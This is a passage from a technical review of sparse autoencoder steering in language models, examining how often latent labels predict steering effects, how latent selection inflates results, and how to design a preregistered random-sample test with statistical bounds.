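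Huang and colleagues then tested whether labels predict effects by copying neuron values from one run of the model into another. In one kind of task, the model is given "The year after 2023 is" while selected neurons are set to the values they had when the year was 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. They tested four types of concept, including verbs and locations, on groups of neurons with related labels. Except for numbers, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity followed the relevant words worked much better, so the information was present in neurons that the labels were poor at identifying.

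These results concern neurons and don't carry over directly to SAE latents. For example, Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the answer as predicted, but changing a single latent sometimes does.

Later researchers applied similar ideas to SAEs. Paulo and colleagues, who automatically labelled millions of latents, added a score based on interventions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen write that this score identifies latents that activation-based scores miss. Gur-Arieh and colleagues labelled units by their effect on the output, and found that labels based on activating text often miss that effect. According to Puri and colleagues, combining the two kinds of evidence gave more accurate labels.

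### A thousand random latents

Puri and colleagues measured both sides on a random sample of 1,000 latents from layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2. Two of their scores, clarity and responsiveness, concern the text that activates a latent. For clarity, a language model writes new passages from the label, and the score measures how reliably those passages activate the latent more strongly than ordinary text does. Responsiveness makes the same comparison using existing passages that a model judges to contain the concept. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

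Their steering score is called faithfulness. The researchers let the model continue 50 random passages for 30 tokens each, with the latent set to −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 or 50 times its maximum activation. A second model judges which continuations contain the labelled concept. If *R*₀ is the share with the latent at zero and *R*ₘₐₓ the largest share at any factor, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0} .$$

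If 2 percent of continuations contain the concept at a steering factor of zero and 30 percent do at the best factor, the score is 0.29. With Neuronpedia's labels, the latents averaged 0.17. The same model's neurons averaged about 0.01.

This average isn't a pass rate either, because it could mean that 17 percent of latents bring in the concept every time and the rest never do, or that every latent does so about one time in six. Only latents that scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness went on to the steering test. Counting the excluded latents as zeros would lower the average, and leaving them out would restrict it to latents with relatively good labels.

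The procedure can inflate scores. It doesn't check whether the text is still coherent, a limitation the authors acknowledge, so at 50 times the maximum activation, a continuation could count as a success by repeating a single relevant word. It also keeps the best factor without retesting it on new passages, which could reward lucky results. But the neurons were also scored at their best factor and still came close to zero, so luck probably contributed little.

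The procedure may also be too strict, because it tests no strengths between 1 and 10 times a latent's maximum activation, and some latents may steer usefully only in that range. Louapre's Eiffel Tower latent on Llama, for example, worked best at about 1.8 times its maximum and produced gibberish above about 4 times.

Puri and colleagues compared different labels for latents from the same dictionary. They wrote their own labels from activating text, using a better prompt and cleaner data than Neuronpedia. This raised average clarity from 0.43 to 0.57, but faithfulness stayed at 0.17. Showing the labelling model 50 example passages instead of five raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60, again with no change in faithfulness. Faithfulness clearly changed only with very poor labels, falling to 0.10 when a Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote them.

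In a separate comparison, Puri and colleagues ignored the activating text and labeled each latent with the ten words its direction promotes most strongly. They found an average faithfulness of 0.29 for these labels, compared with 0.21 for both Neuronpedia's labels and their own. This is partly circular, since a direction that promotes certain words should make those words more common. But it supports the conclusion that a better description of what activates a latent isn't necessarily a better description of what it does.

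### Samples from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) came closest to cleanly measuring how often latents steer as their labels say. They drew 100 latents at random from Neuronpedia and steered each one using its existing label, as a baseline for their own labelling method. They tested each latent on 20 instructions, twice as many as in AxBench, with 20 candidate strengths. They chose the strength on three quarters of the instructions, scored it on the rest, and averaged over repeated splits.

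They describe the results as largely consistent with AxBench, but present them as averages on a plot and don't count how many of the 100 latents worked. They have published all the generated texts and ratings, so someone else could choose a pass mark and count the latents that meet it. With 100 latents, the uncertainty would be moderate. If 35 passed, the 95 percent interval for the base rate would run from about 26 to 45 percent.

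Duan tested larger samples, 300 latents in each of four models. He added each latent's direction at one fixed strength, in contexts where the latent was strongly active, weakly active or inactive. He then measured whether the effect on the next token had the same direction across contexts and how much the addition disturbed other latents. Neither measure uses the label, so a latent could have a perfectly consistent effect that has nothing to do with its description.

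*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) doesn't test labels either, but it includes a random comparison group, which many steering studies lack. The researchers pushed latents by one, two and four standard deviations of their activity while a model answered multiple-choice questions, then measured the change in the model's preference between answers. The change grew steadily with the strength of the push in 51.8 percent of 8,256 combinations of a selected latent and a question. For randomly chosen active latents, the figure was 46.6 percent. Without the random group, researchers might have taken the 51.8 percent as evidence that their selection worked, even though most of that effect appears without any selection.

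The preregistered screen of Qwen latents doesn't provide a better basis for estimating how many latents steer as their labels say, so AxBench's figures remain the best available. Those figures cover only Gemma 2 models and Neuronpedia's labels.

### From 16,384 latents to 100

Khan and colleagues report a rate, and their method shows how much it depends on which latents are counted. They wanted to predict which latents would be easy to steer. In their main setting, layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2, they started with a dictionary of 16,384 latents and kept the 300 whose activity on harmful requests most exceeded their activity on neutral text.

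They then removed latents that had almost no effect on the model's next-token probabilities. To be kept, a latent only had to shift about half a percentage point of total probability. Exactly 100 latents remained in five of the six Gemma settings, which suggests they also capped the number. All 300 latents passed on Llama 3.1.

They steered each remaining latent at eight positive strengths on 100 harmful requests. A latent passed if any of these strengths produced the required 10-point rise in refusals.

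| Setting | Latents tested | Missed the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | 100 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 100 | Not reported, because the text broke down |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layers 15 and 23 | 300 each | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 113 | 13% |

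In the main setting, 88 of 100 latents passed. The experiment provides little information about the other 16,284. If none of them could raise refusals this much, the rate for the whole dictionary would be 0.5 percent, and if all of them could, it would be 99.9 percent. Even for the 300 latents on the shortlist, the rate could be anywhere from 29 to 96 percent. The filters were sensible for comparing latents that might plausibly affect refusal, but quoting the 88 percent without mentioning them is misleading.

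Khan and colleagues removed outputs that were very short, repetitive or improbable, about 24 percent of the total at layer 20, and calculated refusal rates from the rest. This can make a latent pass even when steering reduces the number of refusals. Suppose the unsteered model refuses 15 of 100 requests, and under steering 60 answers are broken and 12 of the other 40 are refusals. The measured rate rises from 15 to 30 percent, although the number of refusals has fallen. Khan and colleagues also left layer 24 of the smaller model out of the main analysis because the text had broken down at most strengths.

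The test was also the same for every latent, whatever its label. A latent labelled "chemical weapons" would pass if it made the model refuse more often, even if the model never mentioned weapons, while one labelled "cooking" would fail if it only made the model add recipes to every answer. The 88 percent is therefore the share of selected latents that can increase refusals, not the share that steer as labelled.

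A latent whose direction is close to those of many other refusal latents could pass the test largely because steering it also pushes the others. Khan and colleagues found that latents whose directions lie close to many others tended to need less steering strength, and this is their explanation. In the larger Gemma, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of the selected latents as the neighbours of resistant ones.

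### Three causes of failure

If steering with a latent labelled "tennis" doesn't make the model write about tennis, the label may be wrong. The latent may also detect tennis accurately but have little effect on what the model writes, or the experimenters may have steered too weakly or too strongly. A failure rate counts all three together, although they have different remedies and different implications for SAEs.

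Testing a latent on new text often reveals a wrong label. If a latent is labeled "tennis" but passages about tennis don't activate it, or passages about cricket activate it just as strongly, the label is wrong or too narrow. The low detection scores in AxBench suggest that this is common among Neuronpedia's labels. A label can also describe the activating text correctly but be wrong about the effect of steering. Steering then changes the output clearly and repeatedly, but in a way the label doesn't predict, and a label written from the output should do better on new prompts. Puri and colleagues found that labels based on promoted words were more faithful, as one would expect if some failures are of this kind.

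If a latent only detects its subject, relabelling it won't help. Later layers may make little use of its direction, or the model may also carry the same information in other directions. For each task, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* took the ten active latents most strongly associated with the model's answer and nudged each one up and down by a quarter of a standard deviation. The nudges typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of one percent. The associations were about a hundred times as large as the effects.

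This shows that a latent closely associated with the output doesn't necessarily affect it. The latents might still be useful for steering, because small nudges are a poor guide to the effects of strong ones. AxBench also suggests that association doesn't guarantee an effect, since the best detectors in the dictionary steered no better than the labelled latents. Similarly, Arad and colleagues, cited by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, found that latents rarely score highly on both input and output.

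Deciding whether a steering failure is due to the strength requires results across the whole range of strengths. If the highest strength tested had no visible effect and the text was still fluent, the experiment stopped too early. If the text was intact at one strength and broken at the next, the useful range may lie between them. A steering test shows that a label has failed only if the strengths run from no effect to broken text, in steps small enough to catch any effect in between, and the predicted change never appears.

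Khan and colleagues think that the 46 percent of latents that did not steer as their labels say at layer 36 needed more strength than the experiment allowed. Pushing these latents hard in the opposite direction substantially reduced refusals, which they took as evidence that the latents could affect refusal. That may be right, but their keyword classifier counts broken text as non-refusal. For this reason, its results matched an independent judge's on only half of the outputs at the highest positive strength. The drop in refusals under an equally strong negative push could therefore be due to broken text.

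A failure can have more than one of these causes, and no study has sorted a random sample of failures by cause. Steering strength was probably not the main problem in AxBench, because it tried 14 strengths for each latent, although it used only five instructions to choose among them. Wrong labels and weak effects are therefore likelier explanations for most of the latents that never produced an acceptable answer. In their reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen got much higher scores with new labels, which supports wrong labels as the explanation, but they also selected which latents to keep.

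## When choosing latents is legitimate

AxBench steered labelled latents from the dictionary with little selection, and most of them failed in the settings where failures can be counted from its figures. Several teams have since reported that choosing which latents to steer gives far better results. Choosing latents isn't in itself cherry-picking, and for some purposes it needs no justification.

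A team needs only one success to show that a dictionary contains a latent that steers as labelled, however many failures came first. Likewise, a practitioner who wants a model to write more cheerfully needs one latent that reliably has this effect, and testing 499 useless ones first takes only some computing time. The practitioner needs good evidence about the chosen latent, from prompts that weren't used in the search, but can ignore the rest of the dictionary.

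A team may also choose latents to test the selection criterion itself. Suppose it claims that latents usually steer well if they have some property that anyone can measure before steering. Testing this requires picking latents with that property. Leaving out the others is no more a flaw than enrolling only patients with high blood pressure in a trial of a blood pressure drug.

### Selecting by rule and selecting by outcome

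These defences don't cover a team that makes a general claim about latents it chose by looking at the results it then publishes. A useful test is whether someone who hadn't seen the final outcomes could have applied the team's selection rule and chosen the same latents. If so, and if the team measures success on fresh data and reports how many latents the rule removed, the result is sound evidence about the kind of latent the rule keeps.

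The rule for choosing latents can use steering results, provided they aren't the final results. For example, a team might steer 500 latents on five prompts each, keep those that worked on at least three, and test them on 50 new prompts. As with tuned strengths, testing on new prompts prevents lucky selections from inflating the results. If the team instead pools all 55 prompts and keeps the latents with the best totals, luck still inflates the published figures.

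Readers need the number removed to work out what the result implies for the whole population. Write *s* for the share of latents that the rule keeps, *q* for the share of kept latents that steer as labelled, and *r* for the share of removed latents that would have done so. The base rate is then

$$p = s\,q + (1-s)\,r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s\,q \;\le\; p \;\le\; s\,q + (1-s).$$

If a rule keeps 40 percent of the latents and 60 percent of those steer as labelled, the base rate across all latents could be anywhere from 24 to 84 percent. Steering a random sample of the removed latents would narrow that range by estimating *r*, the share of removed latents that steer as labelled. It would also show whether the rule is useful, because if *r* were also 60 percent, the rule would be no better than picking latents at random.

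Khan and colleagues' cut from 16,384 latents to 100 counts as selection by rule, since it didn't depend on the refusal rates they later measured. Duan was more careful about testing on fresh data. He wanted to predict which latents would steer consistently and disturb few others, using measurements that need little compute and are made before steering. To check the predictions, he ranked latents he hadn't used to build the predictor and measured their effects in new contexts. He treats the best predictor as specific to each model, so anyone using such a filter on another model would probably have to refit it.

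### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that SAE steering had done badly partly because researchers were steering the wrong latents. The paper distinguishes latents that mainly detect patterns in the input from latents that mainly influence the output, and scores each latent for both roles.

Both scores use the list ℓ of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most strongly. The list comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and token-scoring matrix directly to that direction.

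For the input score, Arad and colleagues take between 20 and 100 passages in which the latent is strongly active and note the token at which it peaks in each. If *T* is the collection of those tokens, the score is the share of them that the latent also promotes:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|} .$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent's value by ten times the activation of whichever latent is most active. They then find the promoted token that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token. If that token has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, the score is

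$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \Bigl(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Bigr)\, p .$$

On a neutral prompt the unsteered term is close to zero, so one run of the model is enough, and the calculation takes about six seconds per latent. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is almost exactly 1 for any token with a real chance of appearing. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the steered model's next token is the most likely of the 20 tokens.

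They scored 100 random latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. Most had an input score or an output score near zero, or both. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. Both scores were low in the layers that followed, and in the last third the early pattern reversed. A few latents scored highly on both, but these often steered slightly off target. For example, one whose top promoted token was "contact" made the model write repeatedly about "lenses".

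In one of their examples, a latent in layer 8 that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the output became "school school school", as if the model were continuing from the word "primary". In another example, a latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at its best strength produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

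The input score doesn't measure how good a latent's label is. If the hair latent peaks on words that tend to come just before "hair", someone could describe those passages accurately and the score would still be zero, because the tokens don't match. So we can't estimate how often labels fail from how few latents have two high scores.

To test the output score as a filter, Arad and colleagues steered each latent on 50 short openings such as "She saw a" and counted how many of the next 20 tokens were ones the latent promotes. Without a filter, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Filtering out every latent with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60 percent of them and raised the average by about 0.4. A threshold of 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. The filter also helped within the later layers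 alone, so its benefit doesn't come only from selecting late layers.

However, the rule and the test are closely related. The rule keeps latents whose promoted tokens become likely on one prompt, "In my experience,", and the test counts the same tokens on 50 prompts, including that one. The experiment shows that an effect on one prompt usually carries over to others, but it doesn't use the latents' labels.

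### The filter on AxBench

Labels do matter in the second test. Arad and colleagues used AxBench's 1,000 labelled latents from layers 20 and 31 of the larger Gemma. They used some of the instructions to choose steering strengths and the rest to score them, as AxBench had.

| Latents or method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Their run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
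| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE latents, as AxBench published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The nearly threefold improvement the paper describes comes from comparing its strictest filter with AxBench's published scores. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered run, that filter raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and by 21 percent at layer 31, so the rest of the improvement did not come from filtering.

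Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini, and combined the scores in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three scores for each answer and then averages over the answers, while Arad and colleagues average each score over the answers first and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Neither answer is acceptable, and AxBench's method gives 0, but averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a final score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result, so it probably accounts for some of the increase.

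At layer 31, filtering raises the latents' score above that of ReFT-r1, the method that learns one direction from examples. But ReFT-r1's score covers all 500 concepts at that layer, while the filtered score covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, and those may be easier for any method. A fair comparison would score ReFT-r1 on the same concepts. The paper doesn't report how many passed at each threshold, so readers can't use its results to bound the base rate either.

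The results make a good case for steering as a tool. A practitioner with a list of candidate latents can compute their output scores in a few minutes and avoid many that would have done nothing. But the results don't support the claim that labels in general predict effects. A latent that fails the filter still has its label, so someone browsing the labels couldn't tell that it had failed. The filter can also be wrong. The output score of Louapre's Eiffel Tower latent would depend on promoted words that have little to do with the tower.

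### Labels from human tags

In their reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They select latents and also replace the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, and used the topic tags that users had given their posts as the candidate labels.

A latent counts as detecting a topic in a post if it is active on more than a share τ of the post's tokens. To compare these detections with a tag, they use a version of the F1 score, which combines precision (how many detections are right) with recall (how many tagged posts the latent finds):

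$$F = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} .$$

*TP* is the number of tagged posts that the latent detects, *FN* is the number it misses, and *FP* is the number of untagged posts it wrongly detects. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 1 percent of posts, *w* is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. This favours latents that stay active through much of a post on the topic and are inactive elsewhere.

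They then dropped tags with too few posts, dropped latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Across 11 forums, this left at most 550 pairs per layer, from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents.

Labels from several forums scored about as well as AxBench's fine-tuning method, LoRA, but below prompting. When scored only on whether the concept appeared, the latents came close to prompting. For example, when a model steered with a latent labelled "alcohol" was asked for the French for "good evening", it replied "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

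Jørgensen and Hansen made part of this selection by outcome. They adjusted π₀ and the minimum number of posts by hand to improve concept scores at layer 32 on seven of the forums. But they kept layer 17 and the other four forums out of the tuning and reported the results for those too. They also reported that the method didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

The reply differs from AxBench in several ways, including the layers, the sparsity of the SAEs, and clamping instead of adding a direction. Comparisons in the reply separate the effects of some of these changes. Sparsity made little difference. With their original Neuronpedia labels restored, the selected latents still steered better than randomly chosen latents with Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better latents rather than writing better labels. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's,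 possibly because the new ones are simpler. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but its score comes from AxBench's concepts, so the comparison with LoRA probably favors the latents.

Latents chosen purely for how well they detect a topic steered towards it nearly as well as latents chosen using the output score too. This is good evidence that a label can predict a latent's effect if someone has carefully checked the label against human judgements of the text.

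Jørgensen and Hansen's result is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations are a poor guide to which latents will steer. AxBench had also tried choosing latents by how well they detect a concept, and found no benefit. The results may differ because AxBench needed a latent for every concept on its list, however poor the best candidate was, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches. The activation scores also differ. Arad and colleagues measured the overlap between the tokens where a latent peaks and the tokens it promotes, which is a narrow, word-level property, whereas a latent that is active throughout posts about baseball has to follow the subject.

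### The labelled latent in 31 of 500 sets

*Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders* (Gerlach, 2026) keeps all 500 AxBench concepts and chooses latents for each one at layer 31 of the larger Gemma. For each concept, the method starts with 72 texts that contain it and 72 that don't. It ranks latents by how much more often and more strongly they are active at the end of the texts that contain the concept, and lists the tokens that the top candidates promote. A language model then picks a small set of latents whose tokens fit the concept, and the method takes a weighted sum of their directions.

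The combined directions scored 0.351 on average. AxBench reported 0.140 for the labelled latent alone and 0.401 for ReFT-r1. Gerlach chose one steering strength on a small separate set and used it for all concepts. All 500 concepts stayed in the test, so dropping harder ones can't explain the gain. Because the gain comes from combining several latents, it can't be credited to any one of them.

Each concept came from a latent's label, but the set included that latent for only 31 of the 500 concepts (6.2 percent). *Results*, the SAELogits web page, presents this as evidence that a latent can respond to a concept without being able to induce it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the study didn't test steering with each excluded latent individually. A latent could be excluded because it was inactive at the end of the texts, or because the judge rejected its promoted tokens. The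 judge's standard instructions also require it to drop a latent that promotes the same tokens as another.

AxBench's figures show that an excluded latent has not necessarily failed. At this layer, at least 32 percent of the labelled latents, or 160 of the 500, gave one or more acceptable answers. At most 31 of those can have entered Gerlach's sets, so the method passed over at least 129 latents that had worked at least once. The 6.2 percent measures how often two ways of choosing a latent agree, not the share of labels that are right.

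SAELogits also proposes purity, the average score of a latent's promoted tokens, as a quicker way to predict which latents will steer. It compares two latents for joy. One promotes forms of "appreciate" and has a purity of 18.3. When the model was steered with it, the text broke down before any joy appeared. The other promotes forms of "celebrate" and has a purity of 100, and steering with it produced a coherent, joyful story. Purity can be computed without running the model, but a single pair of examples can't show how well it works.

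### Partly random sets that beat the top-ranked ones

When researchers steer with many latents, they usually rank them by some statistic, such as the difference in average activation between toxic and harmless text, and take the top *k*. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four such rankings on three tasks. Success rose quickly as they added latents, then levelled off or fell, so the lower-ranked latents added little to success or reduced it.

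Liu and colleagues also compared the top 100 latents with 32 mixed sets, each made of the top 50 and 50 more drawn at random from the next 100. Some mixed sets steered better than the top 100, which they take as direct evidence that better combinations exist. That may be true, but those sets could also have done better by chance. If each mixed set had only a 5 percent chance of beating the top 100 by accident, the chance of at least one doing so in 32 draws would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 percent. The winning sets would need a second test on new prompts.

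Another of their experiments suggests that the rankings are informative. When they kept a core of high-ranked latents and filled the remaining places with random ones from a wider pool, success rates were about 1 to 5 points below those of the standard top *k* under all four rankings. Filling those places with latents whose directions resemble those of the core raised success by 1 to 2 points.

Their list of selected latents also shows that steering can work with latents whose labels seem unrelated to the task. For the task of making Gemma 2 2B less toxic, the latent ranked first by average activation is labelled on Neuronpedia as relating to creativity and personal expression in arts and design. The third is labelled for medical test results. Only the fourth and fifth, labelled for anger and vulgar language, are obviously related to the task. Steering with a set chosen by this ranking still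 raised the success rate from about 63 to 74 percent.

### Scores that point the wrong way

A selection score can also predict the wrong direction of effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* examined the probe coefficient, which is the slope of a line relating activation along a latent's direction to the model's confidence in an answer. A positive slope suggests that pushing in that direction should make the answer more likely. For the latents with the largest slopes, steering had the opposite effect to the one predicted in 50 percent of cases on GPT-2, 43 percent on Gemma 2 2B, 21 percent on Gemma 2 9B and 40 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

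The paper warns against reading too much into these shares, because nearly half the signs were also wrong in a simulation where each slope differed from the true effect only by sampling noise. Better evidence comes from 80 cases where both the slope and the estimated effect were clearly different from zero. The signs were opposite in 22 of them (28 percent).

A gradient gives a much better estimate for small pushes. It measures how quickly the answer's probability changes as the activations start to move along the latent's direction, and it takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. The researchers tested 28 combinations of model and task, and counted how often each score identified the candidate latent with the strongest steering effect. Random picks would have been right in about 3.3 of the 28.

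| Size of the push | Gradient | Feature-importance statistic | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Latent's maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Twice the maximum | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

These counts use the same prompts for the gradient and the steering, so they may be somewhat too high. In a separate test, the researchers used four fifths of the prompts to choose sets of up to ten latents, then set those latents to zero on the remaining prompts. In all 28 combinations, the sets chosen by gradient changed the answer more than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by the probe coefficient. The test measures only the size of the change, so a latent could do well even if its label were completely wrong.

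The gradient's advantage mostly disappears by the time steering reaches five times the maximum activation, the strength at which many published demonstrations begin. A team that plans to steer that hard will probably have to choose its latents by trying them at that strength, on prompts it leaves out of the final test.

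## How to run a test that could fail

A steering test is informative only if a wrong label would probably fail it. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), a position paper, asks researchers to consider how likely their method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. Steering a hand-picked latent at a strength tuned on the published prompt is very unlikely to reveal that.

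Suppose a team wants to know what share of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary steer as labelled, but can test only 100 of them.

### The population and the draw

The team first writes down which latents the result will describe by specifying the model, layer, SAE, source of the labels and any exclusions. It has to fix the layer before steering anything because, as Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?*, choosing the layer where an intervention works and then reporting that it works there is a search.

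Leaving out latents that never activate is reasonable, because there is no activating text to label them from. But rare latents can look dead in a small sample of text. Duan estimated how often each latent is active using one token from each of 2,048 passages. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would have an 81 percent chance of never activating in such a sample. The team should therefore use millions of tokens and report how many latents it removed. Suppose 16,000 latents remain.

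A computer then draws 100 of them, using a recorded random seed so that others can repeat the draw. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) shows that this is practical on a large scale. It trained 90 SAEs on three models and, for each SAE, drew 100 latents at random from 1,000 that a language model had scored for interpretability.

A plain random draw could by bad luck include very few rare latents, or very few with weak labels. The team can prevent this by dividing the population into groups first. In the example it splits the latents at the median activation frequency and again at the median label score, meaning how well the label predicted activations on new text. It then draws from each of the four groups in proportion to its size, so the share of successes in the whole sample directly estimates the base rate. If the team instead drew extra latents from a small group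 to study it more closely, it would have to weight the results:

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\, \frac{s_h}{n_h} ,$$

where *W*ₕ is group *h*'s share of the population, *n*ₕ the number of latents drawn from it and *s*ₕ the number that steer as labelled.

### A prediction for every label

Someone who has seen only the labels, not the activating texts or any steered output, now writes down a prediction for each one. For "references to pigeons and airborne topics", the prediction might be that the text will be mainly about pigeons or flight, and that merely naming a bird doesn't count. Ronge and colleagues' answer about the American robin would then probably fail, and nobody could count it as a success afterwards by arguing that a robin is airborne.

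The prediction also has to give a direction. Steering a latent labeled "gender bias awareness" could increase bias or reduce it, so the writer has to choose one or record that the label predicts neither. Some labels will allow no checkable prediction. Latents with such labels must stay in the sample, because removing them would limit the test to latents with clear labels.

Suppose nine of the 100 labels are like this. The team can count them as failures, on the grounds that a label predicting nothing hasn't predicted the effect, or report them as a separate category. The team has to decide which before the run. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, lists every prediction in a ledger as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never converts an unscoreable prediction into a pass or a failure.

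### Prompts, strengths and the pass mark

The team picks 30 everyday prompts at random from a public list and uses the same ones for every latent, so it can't tailor a prompt to a label. It uses 10 of them to choose the steering strength and holds out the other 20 for the final test.

The strength rule in the example covers eight values, given as fractions of the activation norm, that range from no visible effect to broken text. For each latent, the team picks the value that gives the most coherent successes on the ten tuning prompts, or the weaker value in a tie. It then scores that strength once on the held-out prompts. If the text doesn't change there, the latent fails. Eftekharizadeh rules out raising the strength until the text changes, because that is also a search.

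In this example, a latent passes if at least ten of its 20 held-out completions are coherent and show the predicted effect. This threshold is a judgement about what "steers as labelled" should mean, but the team can calculate its consequences in advance. If results on different prompts are independent, a latent that works 60 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of passing, and one that works 30 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance.

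The pass mark also has to account for how often a concept appears without steering. If a concept appears in 20 percent of unsteered completions, a latent that does nothing has a 0.3 percent chance of passing. If it appears in 40 percent, the chance is 24 percent. The plan therefore also requires a rise of at least 30 percentage points over the unsteered rate. For a concept that starts at 40 percent, this means 14 successes out of 20, which reduces the chance of a false pass to 0.6 percent.

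Before settling on a coherence test, the team should try it on text it already knows to be coherent or incoherent, including the comma-separated repetition that passed the preregistered check in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's screen of 50 latents. The team should also test the judge, which should pass answers from a model told to write about the concept and fail ordinary answers presented as steered ones. The team can then fix any faults it finds before seeing any results.

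### Depositing the plan, running it and scoring

The team then deposits the plan somewhere that records the date. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), which proposed the practice for research on language processing, recommends websites such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted. A version-control system also works if the record is public. *Natural Ungrokking* froze its plan under a named tag, added later changes as dated amendments and released the plan with the code. A private repository is weaker evidence because its owner can alter the dates.

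*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies that treat language models as experimental subjects, and most of it also applies to steering. Researchers using it list the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the judge's model and instructions, and the rule for unusable answers. They also report how many versions they tried in pilot work, and must confirm that data collection hasn't started.

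Each latent needs 80 completions to choose a steering strength and 20 held-out completions for the test, so 100 latents need 10,000, slightly fewer than Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's screen. A judge then scores the held-out completions blind, mixed with unsteered ones.

Broken text counts as a failure, and the number of completions per latent stays at 20. Suppose the results are these:

| Group | Latents drawn | Steer as labelled |
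|---|---|---|
| Often active, high label score | 30 | 17 |
| Often active, low label score | 20 | 6 |
| Rarely active, high label score | 20 | 9 |
| Rarely active, low label score | 30 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 38 |

Of the 62 failures, nine had labels too vague to predict anything from, 14 would have passed if broken text had counted, and 39 didn't show the predicted effect often enough. If the team accepted broken text, the pass rate would rise from 38 to 52 percent. If it dropped the 14 broken cases and the nine vague labels, the rate would be 38 of 77, or 49 percent. All three figures describe the same outputs, so the team has to specify in advance which one is the result.

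A rule for excluding whole settings needs to be equally precise, leaving no room for borderline cases. Khan and colleagues decided to include a setting in their main analysis only if fewer than 50 percent of its latents failed to meet the criterion. They then excluded one where 46 percent failed, calling it borderline.

### How many latents to test

The result of 38 out of 100 is an estimate, and the Wilson interval gives a range for the true base rate. For a sample share *p̂* from *n* latents, its limits are

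$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95 percent.}$$

Here the limits are about 29 and 48 percent. The team can conclude that, under its test, most latents in this dictionary don't steer as labelled, but it can't tell whether the base rate is 30 or 45 percent.

The precision depends on the number of latents and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary. One hundred random latents say nearly as much about 12 million as about 16,000. To get a margin of error *d*, the team needs roughly

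$$n \approx \frac{z^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

latents. In the worst case, *p* = 0.5, this is 96 latents for a margin of 10 percentage points and 384 for a margin of 5. Halving the margin costs four times as many latents.

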